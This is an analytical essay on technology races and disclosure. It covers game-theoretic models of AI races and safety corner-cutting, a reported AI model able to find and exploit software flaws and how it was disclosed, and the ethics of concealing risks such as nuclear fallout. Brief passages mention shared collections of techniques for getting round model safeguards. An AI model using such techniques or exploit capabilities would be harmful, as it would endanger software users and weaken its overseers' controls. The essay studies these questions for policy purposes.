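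In this model, firms that keep their failures secret learn more slowly and invest later, but firms only break even whether or not they share. Sharing brings no net gain because firms use the information to invest sooner. A firm that shares less than its rival also has an advantage, since it learns from the rival's failures while hiding its own. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making the race less winner-take-all before promoting disclosure.

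Openness may do more good when people can build on each other's successes. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares competitions where entrants could see the best solutions so far with ones that hid them at first, and finds that disclosure can speed up progress. Entrants who can't see the best solution must either improve their own, which is usually weaker, or attempt a bigger leap. A competition can require everyone to publish, but firms and governments in a race usually have to decide for themselves whether to do so. Faster progress is also not always better, because rushing a dangerous technology can cause a disaster.

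## Whether ignorance of rivals makes a dangerous race safer

In the races described so far, a firm that hurried put only its own money at risk. If the technology is dangerous, haste can also cause a disaster that hurts everyone, including the losers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams building the first powerful AI, though the model fits any technology where arriving first matters a great deal. The paper concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but its formulas support this for some races and contradict it for others.

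### Capability minus safety

Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

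A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose North and South are the only teams, and neither knows any capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. If North cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But North has also made its own technology more dangerous, which costs it ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

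se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/2e

If this comes to more than 1, both teams take full precautions.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the same reasoning gives s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team will probably lose, and its precautions matter only if it wins, so it takes few.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins, but it has to stop the weaker one from trying to overtake it. Suppose it leads by Δ. The weaker team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and gets s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It will therefore hold back as long as:

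s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. If the two are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Range 3, enmity 1 | Range 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows its own | 14.8% | 77.8% |
| Both teams know both | 29.6% | 66.7% |

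With the wide range, teams that know only their own capability take full precautions if it is 2 or more. A disaster is therefore possible only if both are below 2, which happens four times in nine, and the risk in those cases averages a third. If capabilities are public, a disaster is possible whenever the lead is less than 1, which happens five times in nine. The risk in those cases averages 53 per cent, because both teams are tempted to cut corners when they are nearly tied. Doubling the range to 6 reduces the overall risk to 3.7 per cent with private knowledge but only to 15.7 per cent with public knowledge, because pairs of weak teams become rare faster than close races do.

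With the narrow range, a team can gain more by skimping on safety than it could ever gain from superior capability. If it can't see its rival, even the strongest possible team doesn't know how far ahead it is, so its safety level is only a third. If it could see that it led by 0.3, it would raise that level to 0.6. Public knowledge is therefore safer here. At an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer once the range exceeds about 1.7, and at an enmity of 1 it is never more dangerous than public knowledge.

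Total ignorance is the safest case throughout, but it is hard to choose because teams must not know even their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A developer with a working prototype can get some idea of its own strength by testing it.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, a range of 3 and an enmity of 1, the risks are 40, 50 and 54 per cent, so five ignorant teams are more dangerous than two fully informed ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

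### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the other side win by luck. If North's score is higher than South's by k, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

Here m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, every competitor is equally likely to win, and as m grows the race becomes more like the one in the 2013 model.

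Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are level. If North cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, so setting the gain against the loss as before gives a safety level of 2/(m × enmity). With an enmity of 0.9:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level in a known tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

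When luck decides most of the outcome, a state gains very little by cutting corners, even if it knows its rival is level. Public knowledge then does less harm in close races, and it still reassures leaders who are far ahead. States that know only their own capability respond less to a fall in decisiveness, because they already expect a gap between themselves and their rival. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly settle the race. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6.

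That figure depends on the other numbers. The 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5 per cent for the same range and enmity, whether knowledge is private or public. The advantage of secrecy in this example therefore disappears again when the race is perfectly decisive. With a somewhat narrower range, public knowledge would be safer even in such a race.

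Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans were spending heavily, concealing their work, and able to forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb.

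This fits the idea that decisiveness rose, but the war was already a reason for both the spending and the secrecy. The advice is also hard to follow in practice. A rival that learned in the open early phase that it was almost level will still know roughly where it stands once secrecy begins, so a government would have to close its laboratories before the race became close, without knowing when that would be.

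### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by whether capabilities were public and by how far apart the leader and the laggard were:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| Public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles that could reach America. In 1961 the United States, which had about 40 such missiles, discovered that the Soviet Union had only four. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans took risks because they wrongly thought they were behind, and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this.

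But the United States had about 1,000 missiles by the later 1960s, and it built most of them after learning that it wasn't behind. Fear of being behind can't explain that part of the build-up. Khrushchev was also deceiving the Americans, whereas in the model nobody can create a false belief. And the number of missiles a country builds doesn't show how many precautions it skipped in building them.

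The space race is supposed to show what happens when a close rival's success is public. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the Americans hurried to respond. Their Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad that December, but an army team using a different rocket put up the first American satellite less than four months after Sputnik. The Vanguard explosion killed nobody, though, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less risky than many others. Their example of a disaster is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

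These two cases are also hard to separate. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet long-range missile, which had flown successfully that August. Sputnik made Khrushchev's boasts about missiles more believable. The Soviet Union had revealed what its rocket could do while hiding how few it had, and the table puts the two halves of that policy in separate rows.

South Africa is the worst fit for its place in the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its secret nuclear programme avoided a race because rivals did not know they were behind. They describe its weapons as thermonuclear, but the six it completed were simpler fission bombs. The programme was also not very secret. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari. The Soviet Union told the United States, and international pressure made South Africa abandon the test.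 South Africa was also far behind the superpowers, and its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that most countries far behind the nuclear powers have chosen not to race. But its members also accept inspections, get help with civilian nuclear power and fear punishment if they cheat, and many rely on a nuclear-armed ally. None of this is in the basic model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as capable states that held back, but these two were rivals at a fairly similar level. In the model, openness between such rivals is dangerous, yet they set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and both later joined the treaty.

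The cases illustrate the reasoning but hardly test it. The people who proposed the theory chose one case for each combination, and none of the cases measures how much safety anyone gave up.

The atomic bomb may be a better case, though it doesn't clearly support the theory either. Physicists on the American project worried about German progress, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. That suggests ignorance made the race more dangerous. Yet the United States carried out the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, even though the project's leaders knew by then that they had no German rival.

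### Seeing that a rival has stopped

Rivals may care more about whether the other side is still racing than about how capable it is. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in this position. Each can permanently stop developing its technology and keep profiting from what it has built. As long as either continues development, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits.

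If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and do the same. If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. In one of their examples, firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and the disaster rate is 1 a year. A year's extra development raises a firm's own profits by about 65 per cent, and a year's progress by its rival lowers them by about 22 per cent. Measured in years of current profits, the outcomes are worth:

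- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if one stops and the other never finds out
- 4.7 if one stops and the other finds out after a year on average, then stops too

A firm would rather stop first than race forever as long as detection takes less than 15 years on average. With slower detection, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are others in which both stop.

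Slightly faster detection can also do harm if the firms hardly trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the sort that would ever stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms could still both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, that arrangement fails because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and in every equilibrium they race until disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

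The numbers are extreme, but the distinction is useful because a firm could hide how its technology works, and even how strong it is, while letting its rival confirm that development has stopped. If rivals could see only released products, they might take months to notice that a laboratory had stopped work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar lag in AI, where a firm's internal capabilities become visible some time after it develops them. It assumes that these capabilities pose a risk only when they become visible, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model development itself is dangerous. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a disaster could happen before a rival had seen anything to respond to.

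### What people do when they can see the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

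The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, and that a separate test of people's taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. In a later treatment with a maximum risk of only 10 per cent, people chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time compared with about 56 per cent in the other two treatments.

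The effect in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the four main regressions that included race position found that players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe (p = 0.048). That result applied when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When only the opponent had chosen Safe, players who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe.

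The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice much better. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This could reflect imitation, retaliation or fear of being overtaken, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the link may not be causal.

Everyone in the experiment could see their opponent's progress, choices and accumulated risk, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them safer. If people copy what they see, hiding the opponent's moves might stop Unsafe choices from spreading, but also Safe ones. A version in which some pairs saw only each other's progress and others saw only each other's precautions would help separate the effects of seeing each. Even then, players would risk only their own winnings, while a real disaster would also hurt people outside the race.

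### From models to advice

The 2013 and 2023 models compare races in which everyone is equally well informed. But a government's decision to keep a secret can affect only what its rival knows, which can have quite different results from changing what everyone knows.

In the first example, with a range of 3, an enmity of 1 and private knowledge, a North with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, so its score is 0.75. If a spy reveals North's capability to South and North doesn't suspect it, any South with a capability above 0.75 can win by cutting its safety just enough. North's chance of winning falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The risk of disaster rises from about 15 to 23 per cent, so North's secrecy protects everyone in this example.

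A secret leak can raise the risk even where public knowledge would lower it. In the second example, if South secretly learns that North has the highest possible capability, 0.5, the risk rises slightly, from 67 to 69 per cent. Public knowledge made that race safer than private knowledge because a leader could see its lead and take more precautions. After the leak, North still doesn't know South's capability, so it doesn't change its behaviour, while South, at some capability levels, cuts its safety to overtake North.

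Each side has a reason to find out about the other even when both would be safer not knowing. Each may also announce its own progress, as firms in patent races sometimes do. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each side's information as fixed, although states can disclose or spy. A finding that private knowledge is safer therefore does not show that the knowledge will stay private.

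The models also assume that every team knows exactly how much danger remains at a given safety level, so they leave out the harm secrecy can do by keeping outsiders from finding a team's mistakes. If a team might misjudge its own precautions, secrecy could raise the risk even if it made the race less intense.

A binding agreement to take full precautions could help both sides far more than ignorance. In the second example, each side's expected payoff is 0.375 if neither knows any capability, even its own, 0.25 if capabilities are public, and about 0.17 if each knows only its own. With such an agreement, it would be 0.75. But either side would gain by cheating, so each would need a way to check the other's precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such agreements need.

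## Warning of a danger when rivals are listening

A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability may want to warn the people who could defend against it. If it warns them publicly, its rivals will hear too. They may infer that the laboratory has built something powerful and hurry to catch up, which could make a disaster more likely. The laboratory also has a selfish reason to say nothing, since a warning could end its lead.

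### The Mythos disclosure

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to release the model generally, but gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before other people had similar models. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks, and Anthropic was also talking to US officials.

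*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. More than 99 per cent of the flaws found were still unpatched, and Anthropic's policy was to report those privately to the software's maintainers. For some of them it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. A laboratory can use this method to prove later that it held a secret on the date it published the hash.

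Anthropic withheld mostly information that would have helped attackers, but it published a good deal that would interest a competitor. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote a working exploit 181 times, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues added that nobody had trained Mythos specifically for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could therefore see a warning about hacking as a sign of broader progress. Three of the launch partners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop AI models, so some competitors could try Mythos directly.

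Outside groups confirmed much of the warning. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared scores on about fifteen benchmarks and judged Mythos a major advance in writing exploits.

A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme for security professionals to thousands of people and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. The programmer Willison (2026) saw this as OpenAI's response to Mythos. But OpenAI had started the programme in February, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the new version as preparation for stronger models in the months ahead. Ding points out that we can't tell from public records whether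 Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's schedule. Even if it did, OpenAI was giving defenders more access to an existing model, which is different from rushing to build the next one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter, calling the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview on the podcast Core Memory later that month.

### Why advanced laboratories say less

Ding models the dilemma with two laboratories, again called North and South. North has tested its technology, and only North knows what it found. It may have verifiable evidence of a danger. It may also have made an advance that gives it a contestable lead, meaning that South could still overtake it. Evidence of danger is more common in advanced projects, and q is the probability that North is advanced if it has such evidence.

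If North has the evidence, it can publish it or stay silent. Publishing costs k, perhaps for independent checks or for removing details that would help attackers. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, and only North knows it. North's reward for publishing is b, which includes the value of a lower accident risk and any outside payment. If South responds by speeding up its research, North loses K_H if North is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if it is not.

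A warning proves to South that the technology is dangerous, which makes rushing less attractive, but it also suggests that North is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. South speeds up if it thinks the chance that North is advanced is above a threshold, u. For example, if speeding up brings South a gain of 10 when North is advanced and nothing otherwise, and a loss of 4 in either case, including the added danger, then u is 0.4.

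Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 5 and b = 1.4. If South never sped up, every North with a cost below 1.4 would publish, whether or not it was advanced. South would then believe that 60 per cent of warnings came from advanced laboratories, and would want to speed up. But if South always sped up, an advanced North would never publish, because it would lose 2 to gain at most 1.4. Every warning would then come from an ordinary North, so South would have no reason to speed up.

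In equilibrium, South speeds up with a probability, x, that leaves it indifferent. North publishes if its cost is below b minus its expected loss, so an advanced North publishes with probability (b − 2x)/5 and an ordinary one with probability (b − x)/5. South's belief after a warning must equal its threshold:

0.6(b − 2x) / [0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)] = 0.4, so x = b/2.8

With a reward of 1.4, South speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced North publishes 8 per cent of its dangerous findings and an ordinary North publishes 18 per cent, though both have the same evidence.

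Suppose a government pays laboratories to report, which raises the reward to 2. Advanced laboratories publish 11 per cent of their dangerous findings and ordinary ones 26 per cent, but South's chance of speeding up after a warning rises from 0.50 to 0.71. South still puts the probability that the sender is advanced at 0.4. The higher reward attracts advanced laboratories, but South's greater chance of speeding up deters just enough of them to leave its belief unchanged.

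The share of dangerous findings that lead South to speed up would have doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. An official who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because they would see only that there were more warnings, all true, and that the senders were as advanced as before.

If the reward is 1 or less, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because South would assume that any warning came from an advanced laboratory and would speed up. Ding doubts that this equilibrium would last. An ordinary North has less to lose from South's response than an advanced one, so it is more likely to warn first, and South should assume that an unexpected warning came from an ordinary North.

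### Whether a warning lowers the risk

Suppose a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but South speeding up would raise it by 4. The warning then reduces the risk on balance if the chance that South speeds up is below 75 per cent.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings must lower the risk if North's only reward is a smaller chance of an accident that would also hurt North. North pays to publish and may lose some of its lead, so it will issue a warning only if it expects the defenders to remove more danger than South adds. With an outside reward, this guarantee no longer holds, because North may publish for the money even when the warning raises the risk.

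In the example, let an accident cost North 25. Cutting the chance of one by 3 points is then worth 0.75 to it, and any further reward comes from outside:

| Outside reward | Total reward | South's chance of speeding up after a warning | Accidents prevented per 10,000 dangerous findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 27% | 12.4 |
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 38% | 13.5 |
| 0.65 | 1.40 | 50% | 12.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.00 | 71% | 2.4 |
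| 1.75 | 2.50 | 89% | −12.2 |

A small subsidy helps because North ignores the harm that an accident would do to others, and so warns too rarely. Once the total reward passes 2.1, warnings cause more accidents than they prevent. If North had enough of its own at stake, the best subsidy would be zero.

A frightening announcement can bring outside rewards from customers and investors as well as from a government. If Altman was right about Anthropic's motives, Ding's guarantee does not cover the Mythos warning. The warning may still have made people safer, but Anthropic's willingness to give it would not be evidence of that. The guarantee also fails if a warning protects the sender's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

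### Telling defenders in confidence

North could avoid alerting South by reporting to defenders privately. Suppose a private report reaches fewer defenders and cuts the risk by 2 points instead of 3, which makes it worth 0.25 less to North. Suppose also that the outside reward stays at 0.65 for either kind of report.

An advanced North will give up 0.25 to avoid South's response if its expected loss from that response, 2x, is larger. If South sped up after more than one public warning in eight, every advanced North would report in confidence, and South would know that the public warnings came from ordinary laboratories. So South's chance of speeding up after a public warning falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent. The share of dangerous findings that reach defenders doubles to 24 per cent, and the number of accidents prevented per 10,000 findings rises from 12 to about 57. South's belief after a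 public warning remains 0.4.

Compulsory reporting makes the choice of channel more important. If the law forced North to publish every dangerous finding, South would think each one 60 per cent likely to come from an advanced laboratory and would always speed up. In the example, this would cause 100 extra accidents per 10,000 findings. Compulsory confidential reports would prevent 200 accidents, provided the reports never leaked and laboratories didn't respond to the law by running fewer tests.

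*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. Developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers would report to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders, such as the agencies that protect critical infrastructure. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers commonly tell a program's maintainers about a flaw before they tell the public.

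O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and identified several reasons why companies keep dangerous findings to themselves. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets, have no obvious office to report to, and worry that sharing test results with one another might break antitrust law. None of these reasons is directly about provoking a rival, although a leak could provoke one.

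One of the paper's scenarios, written almost two years before the Mythos announcement, closely resembles what happened. A company discovers during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure and tells the coordinator. Government agencies confirm the finding and use the model to find and fix weaknesses. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

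Anthropic began similar repairs, but it chose most of the defenders itself and announced the capability while nearly all the flaws were still unfixed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers don't know about a capability, or know about it but can't get it. Anthropic gave up secrecy and relied on restricting access. The secret might not have lasted long anyway, with more than 50 organisations involved. The announcement also reached people outside the programme. Carlini and colleagues urged them to install security updates faster and to use models already on sale to look for flaws.

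Leading AI developers already have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This channel keeps information from the public but gives it to the sender's closest competitors, which is almost the opposite of the policy that Ding's model supports. A member with a contestable lead has much the same reason to withhold information there as in public.

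The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of the agreed kinds, including security flaws, collections of tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and safety protocols. These probably reveal less about a company's lead than a new dangerous capability would. In May 2026, the Forum was still asking for clearer legal protection for companies that share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

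A government coordinator could keep a report from the sender's rivals, but O'Brien and colleagues count AI companies among the defenders, partly because these companies may need to check their own models for the same danger. The coordinator could tell them what to test for without naming the company that found the danger, though they might guess which one it was because there are so few leading developers.

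### How well the model fits

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If North's lead were unbeatable, news of it would discourage South, as it does in some patent races, and advanced laboratories would be more willing to speak. In April 2026 the lead looked beatable, and Anthropic itself expected similar capabilities to spread soon.

As Ding acknowledges, the assumption that a warning reveals only the danger does not fit Mythos well, because Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning. If every warning showed whether North was advanced, South would speed up whenever it was. In the example, an advanced North would then not warn for a reward of either 1.4 or 2, while an ordinary North would warn without fear of making South speed up. Anthropic warned anyway, perhaps because it put a high value on the repairs or the publicity, or because it thought its rivals were already working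 as fast as they could, so it had little to lose.

The result that South's belief never changes holds exactly only if North knows South's threshold. If North is unsure of South's cost of speeding up, a higher reward raises South's belief slightly, though by less than it would if South didn't adjust its response. Both reporting and speeding up still increase.

Anthropic also had several rivals, while North has one. Suppose North faced two identical Souths, each of which would harm it as much as the original by speeding up, and neither cared what the other did. Each would respond to a warning by speeding up half as often, so the average number that did so would stay the same. But real competitors also race one another, and if one speeds up, the others may follow.

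In the model, all the benefits of a warning come from defenders who can act on it. When Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos had found. Anthropic had hired experts to check reports before sending them, to avoid swamping maintainers with mistaken ones, and this took time. A published fix can also help attackers, who can study it to find the original flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn a fix into a working attack much faster than the days or weeks a skilled researcher used to need. People who are slow to install updates may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

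If defenders could cut the risk by only 1 point instead of 3, a public warning would lower the overall risk only if South's chance of speeding up were below 25 per cent. With the total reward still at 1.4, that chance is 50 per cent, so the warning would make an accident more likely, though the people in danger might still be owed a warning.

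## What is owed to people put at risk without knowing it

In Ding's model, a warning is worthwhile only if it makes an accident less likely. But people in danger may have a claim to know about it regardless of how a warning affects that likelihood. One basis for the claim is consent, since they never agreed to the risk. Another is a duty to warn, which can fall on anyone who knows about the danger. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) created the fallout that drifted over American farms, so it had to justify both the fallout and its silence about it. The National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use, but because it hadn't created the flaw, it had to justify only what it did after finding it.

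### Consent to a risk

The argument from consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people owes them a justification.
2. People can't consent to a risk, avoid it or prepare for it if they don't know about it.
3. Whoever conceals the risk takes those options away.
4. Concealing a risk therefore needs a stronger justification than imposing it openly.

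The first premise can't mean that everyone exposed to a risk must agree to it. Every driver endangers pedestrians a little, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) defends a right not to be exposed by others to risks of relevant harm, but also gives weight to the rights of those who create the risks.

Contractualists, who think a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, disagree about when to apply that test. The *ex ante* version is based on people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. A vaccine that saves a hundred people in a million and kills one passes easily, because it improves everyone's chances. The *ex post* version also counts the objection of the person the vaccine kills. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that both versions can make compensation part of what permits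 a risky practice. Secrecy gets in the way of compensation too, because people who don't know they were exposed can't claim it. Congress did not set up a compensation scheme for people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests until 1990.

The harm done by concealing a risk depends on what people could have done to protect themselves. Suppose a weapons test gives a family a 1 per cent chance of serious illness, and a warning would let them cut it to 0.2 per cent. The military value of the test might justify the 0.2 per cent that no precaution could remove. The family faces the other 0.8 percentage points only because nobody warned them, so officials have to justify that risk by the value of secrecy, and showing that the country needs the bomb is not enough.

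If the family could have done nothing, concealment adds no illness, but it still stops them from objecting.

### The duty to warn

A walker who sees that a bridge has collapsed should stop the cars heading for it, even though the walker didn't cause the collapse. The duty is stronger when the walker is sure of the danger, when a warning would help and when giving it requires little sacrifice. The duty doesn't depend on consent. The walker should warn even a driver who has knowingly accepted the risks of the road, unless that driver has already seen the gap.

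Under a 2015 directive, if US intelligence agencies learn that somebody intends to kill, kidnap or seriously injure a person, American or foreign, they must warn the intended victim. They can waive this duty if a warning would unduly endanger their sources or methods. But an agency can often tell people that they are in danger without revealing how it knows.

### Silence and lies

Sissela Bok did not think that every secret needs a justification, but she saw dangers in secrecy. She wrote in *Secrets* (1982) that secret practices "protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

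In the passage that Lee reproduces, Bok starts from two presumptions. The first is that any control over secrecy that is legitimate for some people should be legitimate for all, unless there is a special reason. The second is that individuals should have partial control over secrecy about personal matters, which covers a diary but not a government's weapons programme. Under the first, a government that hides its own fallout has to allow a rival to do the same. On these premises, a government that wants to keep a military secret has to justify it, which Bok thought governments could sometimes do. In *Secrets and Deception*, an essay for a naval journal, Bok (1985) accepts that nations often distrust one another for good reason and use secrecy to protect themselves. But secrecy makes the adversary more distrustful, which leads it to arm further, so a government should count that among the harms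 of secrecy.

Withholding is usually less bad than lying because it leaves people free to find out. Somebody who doesn't know whether the local milk is safe can ask, or buy powdered milk, but will probably do neither if an official has said it is safe. People who have no idea that there is anything to ask about are as exposed as if the official had lied, although a liar also abuses their trust.

Staying silent is deception when a person knows that others will take the silence to mean all is well, and wants them to. For example, an official who deliberately leaves a town's flood siren off during a flood is deceiving the people who rely on it.

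### Fallout, film and milk

A month after the first atomic test in July 1945, Eastman Kodak customers complained that their X-ray film was fogged. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997), in *Let Them Drink Milk*, describe how a company physicist traced the problem to packing material from Indiana, over 1,000 miles from the test, and worked out that the test was the cause. When a snowstorm followed the first Nevada test in January 1951, Geiger counters at Kodak's plant in Rochester, New York, read 25 times the normal level. Kodak threatened to sue, and the AEC agreed to give it advance information about future tests.

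*Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (Eisenbud, 1954), an internal memo by the head of the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory, shows how closely the AEC worked with the industry. In spring 1953 the laboratory spoke to the Weather Bureau and the industry's trade association every day, including weekends, for several days after each explosion, and passed on where the cloud was heading and where rain might bring it down. The AEC also sent secret and confidential information to a committee of industry experts with security clearances. Kodak had put its measurable losses since 1951 at $276,701.

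Ortmeyer and Makhijani write that the industry got maps and forecasts throughout the years of atmospheric testing, but the memo suggests that the service was less reliable than that. In 1954, warnings usually arrived after the contamination had begun. Contaminated water forced one company to shut down twice when the AEC had told it to expect no significant fallout. Eisenbud thought the industry's complaints were fair and suggested that the AEC might consider telling companies about foreign tests as well.

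Farmers and parents got nothing like this. Cows that grazed on contaminated pasture passed radioactive iodine into their milk, and it collected in the thyroid glands of the children who drank it. The evidence for this built up over several years:

- In 1953 researchers at Hanford, the government's plutonium site, gave sheep radioactive iodine and concluded from their milk that it would turn up in dairy products.
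- In 1954 research that the AEC had paid for linked iodine in the thyroids of animals in Tennessee to the tests.
- In 1955 scientists from General Electric, which ran Hanford, told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine in the air was ten thousand times too high for grazing animals.

Officials could therefore plead ignorance about milk for the first tests, but hardly for those of 1957.

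People near the test site got some warnings. In 1953 officials asked about 4,500 residents of St George, Utah, to stay indoors for two hours, but nobody told them to avoid local milk. When the Public Health Service tested milk there that year, it took a carton from a shop, though most people in that part of Utah kept their own cows. One of its monitors later recalled that the laboratory treated milk samples with an acid that removed any iodine.

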